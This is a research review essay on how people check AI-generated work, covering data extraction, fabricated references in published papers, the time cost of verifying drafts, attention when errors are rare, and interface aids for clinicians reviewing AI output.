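For outcome data, Cochrane expects two people to extract the same items independently and then compare their answers. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing one of them with an AI tool. The remaining person extracts the data without seeing the tool's answers, so they can't copy its mistakes. A second person then checks the items where the two disagree and settles the differences.

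This arrangement can also catch human errors. In the test on ten drug trials, Claude's answers revealed 21 minor errors in the human data for the 160 items, including a standard deviation of 1.1 that should have been 11.1. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* reports that the AI was right and the human reviewer wrong in 14 fields (3.25%) in one review and 4 fields (1.16%) in another.

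Comparing a person's answers with an AI tool's, like comparing those of two AI systems, misses only the wrong answers they share. Helms Andersen and colleagues compared two AI tools, ChatGPT and Elicit, but didn't measure how often a person and an AI tool share wrong answers. Each tool made 90 extractions from 30 articles. At least one tool made a mistake in 20 of the 90, and both made the same mistake in only one. This is much less overlap than in the multiple-choice tests of many models, perhaps because open questions have more possible wrong answers. The sample is also small, with only 20 faulty extractions.

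Jensen, Danielsen and colleagues (2025) found in *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* that the model gave false data more often when a paper didn't contain the answer. They asked it 22 questions about each of 11 papers in two separate sessions. It answered 92.4% of the questions correctly or satisfactorily and gave false data for 5.2%. The two sessions agreed on 98.2% of the items that the papers reported, but on only 77.2% of those they didn't.

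If the person writes "not reported" and the AI gives a number, the AI may have invented it or the person may have overlooked it in a footnote. A supporting quotation would show which. A quotation can't help when the AI makes the reverse error and enters "not specified" for information that was in the paper. This was the most common error for the customised version of ChatGPT.

A less accurate AI extractor also creates more disagreements to settle. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, reports that the AI extracted 72.9% of items correctly on average and that 25.4% of its cost data were incorrect. Even if the human extractor made no mistakes, the second person would have to look up more than a quarter of the items.

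### Two counts of fabricated references

*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), the *Lancet* audit, examined 2.5 million papers in the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of full-text biomedical papers. For each reference with a PubMed number, a program looked up the paper with that number and compared its details with the reference. An LLM then screened out mismatches that looked like ordinary mistakes, such as an abbreviated title, and the program searched the four databases for the remaining titles.

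The program flagged 4,046 references as fabricated, in 2,810 papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. Three independent reviewers checked 500 entries and found that the program's precision was 91%, which would mean that about 3,700 of the 4,046 were fabricated. The team didn't measure how many fabricated references the program missed.

Yin's team, which estimated 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025, didn't try to decide which individual references were fabricated. Some real references never match a database because of a formatting fault or an obscure source. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, so the team treated it as a baseline and attributed the later increase to LLMs. In simplified form:

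*Hallucinated references = (unmatched share now − unmatched share before LLMs) × number of references*

In August 2025, the excess in PubMed Central was 0.27% of references, or about 8,140. The team added 3,353 from arXiv, 767 from SSRN (social science papers), and 478 from bioRxiv (biology preprints). For the annual figure, the team assumed that the trend up to August continued to the end of the year.

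Including the three preprint servers doesn't explain why this estimate is so much higher than the *Lancet* count. PubMed Central makes up nearly two thirds of the August total, and that one month's estimate is twice what Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years. They counted 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025, while Yin's figures for PubMed Central imply roughly 1,400 per 10,000 in August, about 27 times as many.

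One likely reason is that Topaz and colleagues checked only the 77% of references that had a PubMed number. A nonexistent paper has no number of its own, so the audit could detect a fabricated reference only if it carried a real paper's number. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) suggested that faulty matching software at publishers or PubMed Central attaches many of these numbers to the fabricated references. Topaz and colleagues describe the excluded references as mostly websites, books and reports, but fabricated papers without a number would also have been excluded.

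The *Lancet* count is best read as a minimum. Yin's higher estimate is probably closer to the total, but it depends on the baseline staying the same, so anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would inflate it. The link with AI is plausible, since arXiv papers with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing also had more unmatched references. Both the count and the estimate show a steep rise from mid-2024.

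Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, show how much work it takes to settle individual cases. Their program checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security, and flagged 2,530. Sixteen research assistants then spent about a month looking for the flagged works by hand:

| Result of the hand search | References |
|---|---|
| Real academic work | 1,301 (51.4%) |
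| Website, blog or other non-academic source | 490 (19.4%) |
| Untraceable | 603 (23.8%) |
| Real work with wrong details | 136 (5.4%) |

The untraceable and incorrect references appeared in 604 papers, or 1.07% of the total. But AI can't be responsible for all of them, because the yearly rate was already between 0.76% and 0.98% from 2020 to 2024. It rose to 1.61% in 2025. Yin's team subtracted the earlier average and found an excess of about 105 papers among the 14,607 from that year.

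Xu and colleagues traced one incorrect title, which appeared in 16 papers, to the "cite" button on a website that hosts conference papers. Authors were already copying reference details without checking them before LLMs were available. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with hallucinated references at three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. About half were from EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the three.

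### What moderators and journals remove

Yin's team also followed references through two stages of screening. On arXiv, moderators decide whether to accept a paper but don't systematically check its references. In August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected papers were hallucinated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. Even so, 78.8% of nonexistent references passed moderation. The rest never appeared on arXiv, in many cases probably because moderators rejected the paper for another fault.

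The team also found the published journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references. In those versions, 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained after peer review, editing and the authors' revisions.

That figure is the closest estimate of peer review's catch rate, but it includes only papers published in journals. If an editor noticed a fabricated reference and rejected the paper, and no other journal published it, the calculation omits that reference, so the true rate could be higher. It could also be lower, because an author may unknowingly remove a fabricated reference when cutting a paragraph to save space.

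The top tenth of journals by impact had lower rates of hallucinated references and the bottom tenth had higher rates, but the journals in between showed no clear trend. Papers with more authors also had lower rates. Extra authors may catch more errors, or large teams may rely less on LLMs for references.

Publishers rarely correct fabricated references in published papers. According to The Decoder, 98.4% of the 2,810 affected papers in the *Lancet* audit had drawn no response from their publisher, so only about 45 had. Some had been online for only a few weeks, and a publisher can't correct an error that nobody has reported. The figure therefore measures how rarely anyone finds and corrects these errors after publication, not how well the original reviewers checked the papers.

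People also disagree about what publishers should do. Retraction Watch reports that 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. Topaz would correct a paper if the fabricated references were incidental to its findings and retract it if they were central. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, would retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, partly because doing so might make authors check more carefully.

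### What authors and reviewers say they do

Xu and colleagues surveyed researchers, mostly in computing, and received 94 usable responses. When asked whether they would still verify an AI-supplied reference that looked perfect, 58 of the 75 AI users answered "always" and seven chose a nearly identical option about checking every reference in a database (86.7% combined). Yet 39 of the 94 respondents (41.5%) admitted to copying a reference entry from the internet without checking its content.

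Xu and colleagues see this as a sign that people overstate how careful they are. That may be true, but a researcher could truthfully give both answers. The first question was about references from an AI tool, and the second was about entries from anywhere online, which usually describe real papers. The second question also covered anyone who had *ever* done this, and 26 of the 39 said they did it rarely.

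Of the 30 respondents who had recently reviewed for leading conferences, seven (23.3%) said they check the reference section carefully, 18 skim it and five don't look at it. Twenty-eight look for important work missing from the references, while about 10 look for cited papers that don't exist. Only two frequently click on a link to confirm that a paper exists, and 24 had never suspected a fabricated reference in a submission.

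Thirty volunteers are too few for a precise estimate, and people who agree to answer questions about citations may care more about them than most reviewers do, in which case the typical reviewer checks even less. The answers also fit the view, held by 91.5% of all respondents, that authors are primarily responsible for making sure references are genuine.

### Errors caught before publication

Maxim Topaz began the *Lancet* audit after a fabricated reference got into one of his own papers. He told CBS News (*AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*) that an AI app had inserted it while he was using the app to polish the text. The reference got past Topaz, who had been studying AI for 15 years, and several layers of peer review before an editor noticed it.

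An author who checks every reference and then has an AI system polish the prose can still submit a fabricated reference introduced during the polishing. Authors might not think to check again, because they didn't ask for new references. To catch the error, the author has to check the references after the polishing or compare the reference lists from before and after.

Because the editor caught the error, the reference would not appear in an audit of published papers. Nor would a fabricated reference that an author deletes from a draft or a reviewer questions. The audits therefore show that review sometimes fails, but not how often. If 4,000 fabricated references reach print, authors and reviewers may have caught 1,000 others, a catch rate of 20%, or 36,000 others, a catch rate of 90%.

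Knowing how often LLMs fabricate references doesn't solve the problem. Topaz and colleagues cite estimates that 30% to 69% of LLM-generated references in biomedicine are fabricated, but nobody knows how many references in first drafts come from an LLM. The table below takes the low estimate of 30% and Yin's figure of 0.27% for PubMed Central, and tries three invented values for the missing number:

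| Share of draft references from an LLM | Fabricated references in drafts | Catch rate if 0.27% reach print |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 10% |
| 2% | 0.6% | 55% |
| 5% | 1.5% | 82% |

The cause of any rise in published fabricated references is also uncertain, because researchers could be checking less, or checking as carefully as before but using LLMs more.

Journals could measure how often their review process catches faulty references. They hold the submitted version of each manuscript, including rejected ones, and could run an automated reference checker on a random sample from past years. Staff would confirm the flagged errors by hand, then count how many disappeared during review, how many reached print, and how many were in rejected papers. Reviewers' reports would show whether anyone had spotted them. To measure how many errors authors catch before submission, researchers would need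 the authors' drafts.

The study would also cover only references that don't exist. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI citations are a bigger problem. The invented paragraph, for example, cites a real blood-pressure trial for the wrong outcome. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 48 of the 84 people who answered (57.1%) said they always check that a cited paper contains the claim they attribute to it.

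## What checking costs in time and attention

AI drafts reduce the work of writing but add the work of checking. A researcher who reads every paper a draft cites loses much of the time the draft saved, so the saving is largest for people who don't check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) illustrates this with two analysts who each get an AI draft of a one-page financial brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One compares the draft with the companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes. The second analyst seems to have saved 28 minutes more, but has left the two wrong figures for someone else to deal with.

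### When a check is worth its cost

A check pays when this condition holds:

*Chance of an error × catch rate × harm avoided per caught error > cost of the check*

Suppose a doctor spends three minutes checking each AI-drafted letter, 2% of the letters have a serious error, and she catches 40% of those errors. She catches an error in 0.8% of the letters, so she spends an average of 3 ÷ 0.008 = 375 minutes, or a little over six hours, checking letters for each error she catches. If a better model cuts the error rate to 0.2%, that average rises to 3,750 minutes, or more than 62 hours.

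Six hours is a short time to spend preventing a severe reaction to penicillin, but a long time to spend correcting the name of a clinic. Sixty-two hours might still be worth spending to save a life, but the doctor could also spend them seeing patients. If the letter linked each dose to the medication chart and the check took 20 seconds instead of three minutes, catching one error at the lower error rate would take about seven hours instead of 62.

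The rule treats a check as all or nothing, but a reviewer can also decide how long to look. In Lijo's model, finding an error that is present takes *κ* minutes on average, and the chance that the reviewer still hasn't found it shrinks exponentially with time. A missed error costs *c* minutes to deal with later, and a caught one costs *R* minutes to repair. Another minute of checking is worthwhile until the chance that the draft has an undetected error falls to:

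*κ ÷ (c − R)*

In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with later, so a reviewer should stop checking when the chance of a remaining error falls to 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. This takes about 12 minutes for a draft from a model that is wrong 10% of the time and about 4 minutes if the model is wrong 2% of the time. In both cases, 0.85% of the finished documents contain an error. A better model therefore saves checking time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate until its error rate falls below 0.85%, at which point checking is no longer worthwhile. Lijo found that this exact result depends on the assumed search pattern and doesn't hold under other patterns.

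A hospital has to know the error rate to use either version of the rule. It would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%.

### Trusting a draft too much

A reviewer who underestimates the error rate will check too little. In Lijo's example, if the true rate is above 8.5% and the reviewer believes it is a tenth of that, they spend about 12 minutes less on each draft but lose 33.5 minutes once the extra missed errors are counted. Overestimating the rate tenfold loses them only about 7 minutes, so it is better to overestimate the rate than to underestimate it.

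Lijo tested how trust affects AI reviewers, not people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed 40 AI-drafted briefs, 12 of which had a planted wrong figure. It could look up each of the nine figures in a brief, and its instructions stated that a lookup took 3 minutes and a missed error would waste 10 hours. When told the true error rate of 30%, it checked every figure and missed no errors. When told that the rate was 3%, it checked an average of about two figures per brief and missed 9 of the 12 errors. Telling it to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified reduced the number of missed errors only to 7.

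Based on the times given in the instructions, the misplaced trust saved about 21 minutes per brief and lost 135. But the reviewer was following arithmetic that Lijo had supplied, and a doctor at the end of a shift has no such figures.

Lijo also reanalyses an experiment with management consultants, which is closer to the human case. The experimenters chose a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants working alone took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60.0% were right. Dividing the 11.5 minutes saved by the 24.5-percentage-point rise in wrong answers gives a break-even time of about 47 minutes, so using GPT-4 saved time overall only if someone could correct a wrong answer faster than that. The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have seen little reason to check an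 answer in an experiment.

### Attention when errors are rare

The example of the doctor assumed that she catches 40% of errors whether they are common or rare. Three lines of older research give reason to doubt this.

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers missed more submarines the longer they watched their screens. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem with a simulated radar display called the Clock Test. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session.

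Later studies found that observers often became less willing to report a signal as they learned how rare signals were, even though they could still see them as well as before. Doctors reading drafts can set their own pace and take breaks, so Mackworth's half-hour is a poor guide to how long they can concentrate. The change in willingness seems more relevant, because a doctor who has read fifty drafts without an error may assume that an odd-looking dose is correct.

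Research on complacency concerns people who supervise automation. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system checked for malfunctions, and they had to notice when it missed one. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between low and high every 10 minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, those with constant reliability were much worse at noticing the system's failures than the others.

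The study compared constant with changing reliability, so it doesn't show that people check less simply because a system is better. The most useful result for hospitals may be that participants detected failures very well when monitoring was their only task. A doctor who reviews notes between patients while answering calls has the harder job of monitoring alongside other tasks.

People can also miss rare errors when they have no time limit. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. The searchers missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

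Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a breast-screening service, where about 1% of cases then had cancer. The 14 radiologists who shared the work missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that the service had missed.

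The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the number of cancers, because the radiologists knew the laboratory session was a study. But Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients appeared to be real. They also point out that doubting a rare event is usually sensible. The radiologists raised slightly fewer false alarms in the clinic, though that difference could be due to chance. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) notes that airport screeners show the same tendency and that it has proved hard to reduce.

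The radiologists found 88% of cancers when cancers were common and 70% when they were rare. If the doctor's catch rate fell in the same proportion, from 40% to about 32%, each caught error would take about 4,700 minutes at the 0.2% error rate instead of 3,750. This is only a rough guide, because reading mammograms differs from checking letters. Still, it suggests that the lapse in attention adds much less to the time per caught error than the rarity of the errors, which had already multiplied it by ten.

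### Paying people to stay alert

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, argue that as AI improves, employers must pay more to get workers to check its output carefully. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. An employer usually can't see how carefully someone reads a draft, so it has to reward results. When the AI is nearly always right, a worker who accepts everything gets nearly the same results as one who checks.

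The doctor's three-minute check raises the chance that a letter is correct by 0.8 percentage points. If her only reward were a payment for each correct letter, checking would be worthwhile only if that payment were worth more than 375 minutes of her time. At an error rate of 0.2%, this threshold would rise to 3,750 minutes. The hospital would owe the payment for almost every letter, because almost every letter would be correct.

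Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version. With a fixed payment for each correct output, the cost of sustaining a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to the inverse of the AI's error rate. The cost may grow more slowly under more elaborate schemes, but if payment depends only on accuracy, it still rises without limit as the error rate approaches zero. They propose planting known errors and paying a bonus for catching them, so that the reward for effort no longer depends on how often the AI fails.

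Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* says that an employer facing this problem might reasonably delay adopting the AI, use it without review and accept the errors, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The article suggests that a better option is AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know what to check.

Doctors and researchers aren't paid per correct sentence, and many would check carefully out of concern for patients or their own reputation. Wharton considers professional norms insufficient on their own, but the argument rests on a model of self-interested workers, not on observations of clinicians. The model in the proof also excludes fines. A lawsuit or arXiv's one-year ban can be severe enough to matter even when errors are rare, and unlike a reward, it doesn't have to be paid out for every correct document.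 Such penalties may keep people careful, but they fall heavily on the few whose errors are discovered.

### More drafts than people can read

Even a reviewer who wants to check everything may not have time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the limit as:

*Number of outputs × review time per output ≤ reviewing time available*

A doctor needs 90 minutes to check thirty discharge summaries at three minutes each. If she has only 60, she can leave ten unchecked or spend two minutes on each, and paying her a bonus wouldn't give her more time.

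Better AI doesn't necessarily relax this limit. Naito argues that when errors are rare, reviewers spend less effort judging statements largely because they check less, and that verifying very accurate output can even take more effort, because rare errors are easy to miss. Reviewers still have to work out whether each statement is a fact, an inference or an opinion, and then act on it. Easier drafting may also lead people to produce more. If AI tripled the number of applications to a review agency and better screening halved its error rate, the agency would make 50% more harmful approvals.

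The limit is a hypothesis that Naito hasn't calibrated with data, but patent offices provide some evidence for the effects of time pressure. When promotion left patent examiners with fewer hours for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, which were less likely to be valid on average. If the work keeps growing, hiring only delays overload. At 30% growth a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays it by 2.6 years.

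This argument applies better to journals than to hospitals. Anyone can submit a paper, and in 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two submissions a month. Naito excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff because the hospital controls the caseload and its reviewers may be able to keep up.

### Time spent on notes

Review limits how much time AI can save. Lijo shows this with GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. An expert takes 404 minutes on average to do one of the tasks and 109 minutes to review a finished one. If the expert reviews every output, even a perfect model that answers instantly can make the work only 3.7 times as fast. OpenAI's announcement described leading models as roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure leaves out review time.

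Checking AI output doesn't always use up the time it saves. In systematic reviews, AI-assisted data extraction saved a median of 41 minutes per study, even with a person verifying the results. The saving is smaller for clinical notes. O'Kane and colleagues report that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft from an AI scribe, which saves time only for clinicians who would have taken longer to write the note themselves.

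A trial in ordinary practice compared two commercial scribes with usual care. The changes in time spent on notes were modest, and only one scribe did better than usual care. Most other studies compared the same clinicians before and after they started using a scribe, usually without a control group. They generally found that clinicians spent less time on notes, but in several studies the notes also became longer, which moves some of the work to whoever reads them next.

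Time records usually come from the electronic record system, which logs how long a note was open but not whether the clinician was writing, checking or doing neither. A shorter time could mean that an AI scribe had done the typing or that the clinician had stopped reading closely.

The results for workload are more favourable. Most studies in the review by O'Kane and colleagues found that clinicians reported less burden or burnout, and in the largest survey the share with burnout fell from 50.6% to 29.4%. One study found no significant change. Another found that task load, a score for how demanding the work feels, improved but burnout did not change significantly. Clinicians may feel better because they can look at the patient instead of the keyboard, which would be a benefit even if it saved no time.

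### Time spent on messages

The gap between perceived and measured savings is clearer for AI-drafted replies to patients. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with 162 clinicians in which the time spent reading messages and writing replies didn't change, but the clinicians' scores for task load and work exhaustion improved. In a randomised study that gave some physicians the tool earlier than others, those with drafts spent longer reading, took just as long to reply and sent longer replies. In a third study, 72% of the clinicians surveyed thought the drafts could reduce mental effort, and 41% thought they could reduce time spent on messages.

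Low use of the drafts may hide a small time saving. Clinicians in the first pilot used 20% of the drafts, so if each one they used had saved a minute, the average saving would have been 12 seconds per message. They still had to look at the other 80% to decide against them. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, reviewed 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and also found that measured savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt the burden was lighter.

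*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from Dartmouth, estimated the amount of editing rather than the time it takes. The researchers collected 146,000 patient messages with their clinicians' replies from a rural health system. They used about 144,000 of these conversations as training data and drew the test sets from the remaining 2,000. For each test message, a program compared an AI draft with a clinician's reply and estimated what the clinician would have to add or delete.

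Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved the best result on 100 partly synthetic messages. Its drafts covered 43% of what the clinicians had written, but only 20% of the text in the drafts matched the clinicians' replies. Together, these figures gave an estimated 26% reduction in editing. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) attributes that reduction to TADPOLE, the team's own training method, but the best model trained with TADPOLE reached 25%.

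Neither figure measures time saved. The calculation gives additions and deletions equal weight, although deleting a sentence is quicker than writing one, and it leaves out the time spent reading the draft. It also counts any difference from one clinician's reply as an edit. When Seegmiller and colleagues used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the estimated reduction was only 24%. The best AI drafts were therefore about as close to a clinician's reply as a colleague's reply was, and some clinicians might have sent them with fewer changes than the calculation counts.

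A greater concern is that AI drafts leave out questions a clinician would ask. Clinicians' replies included questions about symptoms 36% of the time, compared with 2% for replies from three small models without extra guidance. Patient Care Online describes a 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux and had persistent nausea. The AI draft suggested changing her diet, but her physician asked whether she might be pregnant. Most of the work in correcting that draft is thinking of the question, since the edit itself takes little time.

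### Why people misjudge the saving

The clearest measurement of how badly people can misjudge AI's effect on their working time comes from programming. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, timed 16 experienced developers on 246 tasks, allowing AI on only some of them. Lijo's reanalysis confirms that the developers took about 19% longer with AI. They believed it had made them faster, and their estimates were off by about 40 percentage points. The tools dated from early 2025, and a follow-up later that year with only nine returning developers found that they were about 18% faster with AI. The slowdown may be out of date, but the developers' error is still a reason to time people instead of relying on their estimates.

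Work can take longer with AI and still be better. In a trial that Lijo cites, physicians took 119 seconds longer per case with AI, but their reasoning scored 6.5% higher. A hospital that measured only time would have counted this as a failure.

### Memory and skill

Some drawbacks would not appear in records of the time spent on a draft. For example, AHRQ expects doctors to remember patients less well when they read their notes instead of writing them, though it offers no measurements from clinicians who use scribes. Doctors might instead remember more if they listen more closely when they aren't typing. A hospital could test this by asking doctors about their patients a week later and comparing patients whose notes the doctors wrote themselves with those whose notes a scribe drafted.

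People may also lose a skill when they stop practising it. AHRQ gives the example of a radiologist who becomes less able to read scans without AI, but again provides no data. In the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, participants' unaided accuracy did not decline, but 40 recordings are far too few to show whether skill declines over months or years.

*The Institutional Window* (2026) sets out a theoretical reason to expect the problem to grow as AI improves. In its model, people learn from the cases they work on in which the AI fails, and forget when they leave cases to the AI. If *p* is the AI's failure rate, *a* the rate of learning and *b* the rate of forgetting, the share of cases that people must work on to keep their skill is:

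*b ÷ (a × p + b)*

This share approaches 100% as failures become rarer. For radiology, the paper estimates that doctors would have to read more than nine in ten scans without decisive help from AI, which would remove most of the reason for using AI.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn nothing from checking a correct output. *The Institutional Window* considers relaxing it and finds that the required share still rises as AI improves, unless correct outputs teach as much as failures. But the rise can become very small. The table uses invented rates, with learning five times as fast as forgetting:

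| AI failure rate | Share of cases if correct outputs teach nothing | Share if they teach half as much as failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 27% |
| 2% | 91% | 28% |
| 0.2% | 99% | 29% |

Under the more generous assumption, people could leave about seven in ten cases to the AI and keep their skill, almost regardless of how reliable it was. But they would have to examine the correct outputs among the remaining cases closely enough to learn from them, and that effort is hard to sustain when errors are rare.

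## Screens and procedures meant to improve human review

Reviewers check poorly when errors are rare and time is short, and wrong advice lowered the scores of physicians in Qazi's study even after a 20-hour course in AI. Designers have therefore tried changing what reviewers see on the screen or what they must do before accepting an output. These changes can help people catch more errors, work faster or feel more certain, but improving one doesn't guarantee improving the others.

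### Warnings from other models

A warning is meant to direct a reviewer's limited attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. Qazi's group tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained to use AI. As in the group's first trial, the physicians reviewed six written cases with optional advice, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. Unlike in the first trial, every physician received serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

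One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes, and a numerical rating and traffic light for the recommendation itself. The trial's registration explains how the light worked. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour:

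- red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy;
- orange if it was above that accuracy but below 100%;
- green if it was 100%.

Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the group's earlier trial, errors in half the advice lowered scores by 14.0 points, so the warnings may have recovered about half of that loss. This comparison is rough because the trials used different physicians and different versions of ChatGPT.

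As in the earlier trial, the score covered the physicians' reasoning as well as their diagnoses, so it doesn't measure how often they rejected wrong recommendations. The warnings may have led some of them to reason more thoroughly without rejecting more of those recommendations.

The same physicians saw both the accuracy figure and the traffic light, so the trial can't show which one helped. The figure may even have been a drawback, since Schlicker and colleagues suspect that hearing about the AI's 96% validation accuracy made their participants trust it too much. To separate the two effects, a trial would need to show some physicians only the figure and others only the light.

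GPT-5.1 gave the advice and was also one of the three models rating it. This probably mattered less in the trial than it would on a ward, because the researchers had supplied the errors, and models are better at rejecting other sources' wrong answers than their own. In ordinary use, GPT-5.1 would be rating its own mistakes. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90%, and the other two models rate a wrong recommendation at 86%. If GPT-5.1 also rates it at 86%, the light is red, but if GPT-5.1 rates it at 100%, the average is 90.7% and the light is orange. Replacing GPT-5.1 with another company's model would help only partly, since leading models share many errors.

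A traffic light suits a single recommendation, but a long summary needs warnings about individual sentences and omitted facts. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that provides both. A model rates how well the source supports each summary sentence, and the system highlights those with weak support. The model also rates how important each source sentence is and whether the summary covers it, and the system highlights those that seem important but missing.

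Bedi and colleagues set the thresholds using documents in which a stronger model had labelled the errors. This let them cap the average share of omissions that the system would fail to highlight, at 15% in the main tests. To stay within that limit on discharge summaries based on several notes, the system highlighted 66% of the source, or about 236 sentences per patient, so a doctor who read every highlight would be rereading most of the record.

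Three clinicians who co-wrote the paper tested an earlier version that highlighted about 25 source sentences per document. Each reviewed 25 summaries, some with highlights and some without. The share of omissions found rose from 50.4% without highlights to 79.0% with them, and reviews took no longer. But the 79.0% includes omissions that the system highlighted and the clinicians did not mark. The clinicians themselves marked 60.3% of omissions when they had highlights, and the difference between that and 50.4% could be due to chance.

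Highlights did not make the edited summaries more complete, either. As measured by a model, editing reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points with or without them. A doctor could therefore be shown the penicillin allergy in a highlight and still leave it out of the discharge summary.

One likely reason is that only 17.7% of the highlights marked a true omission, or four or five of the 25 in a typical document. The warnings about unsupported sentences had no clear effect either. Clinicians corrected or removed 56% of the hallucinated sentences when they had warnings and 47% when they didn't, but they edited 51% of the sentences with a warning and 58% of those without one.

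### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing makes people commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. Without it, reviewers may start from the AI's answer and look mainly for evidence that supports it. A doctor who has already made a diagnosis should be more likely to notice when the AI's answer conflicts with it.

Earlier evidence gave some reason to expect this to work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) names cognitive forcing as a way to reduce overreliance, citing previous research. The study of ear images also had favourable results, but every clinician judged first, so it can't show whether the order helped.

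Schlicker and colleagues compared participants who judged before seeing the AI's answer with participants who saw the AI's answer first, with 24 in each group. Judging first made no difference overall. In the last block of heart sounds, where the AI was always wrong, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% of those who saw the AI's answer first. Based on the reported spread of scores, the 95% confidence interval for this gap runs from about 2 percentage points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that this form of cognitive forcing failed to help than that it did harm.

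In that last block, after giving a first answer, participants saw the AI disagree if they were right and agree if they were wrong. Their unaided accuracy had held up, so the low final score suggests that some of them gave up a correct answer. Cognitive forcing had exposed the disagreement, but participants had only the same recording to help them resolve it.

A doctor who has written down 2.5 mg of bisoprolol and then sees 5 mg in the draft can check the medication chart. In a systematic review, a second person can settle the disagreement. Cognitive forcing may work better in these settings than it did with heart sounds, but the experiment didn't test this.

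Making a judgement before seeing the AI's advice takes extra time and may reduce the benefit of good advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which suggestions improved accuracy when physicians received them before forming a hypothesis, but helped little afterwards. However, Schlicker and colleagues suggest that regular independent judgements might help doctors keep their skills.

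A doctor could list the patient's allergies, medication changes and pending tests before opening an AI-drafted discharge summary. She could then notice if the draft omitted a penicillin allergy, provided she had remembered the allergy or looked it up.

### Explanations of the AI's reasoning

If an AI system explains its answer, a doctor may be able to spot a faulty step. Spitzer and colleagues tested this with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI, while the others received GPT-4's single best diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

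| What GPT-4 provided | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | How often radiologists gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% for the top one | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 63.3% to 80.0% for the top one |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

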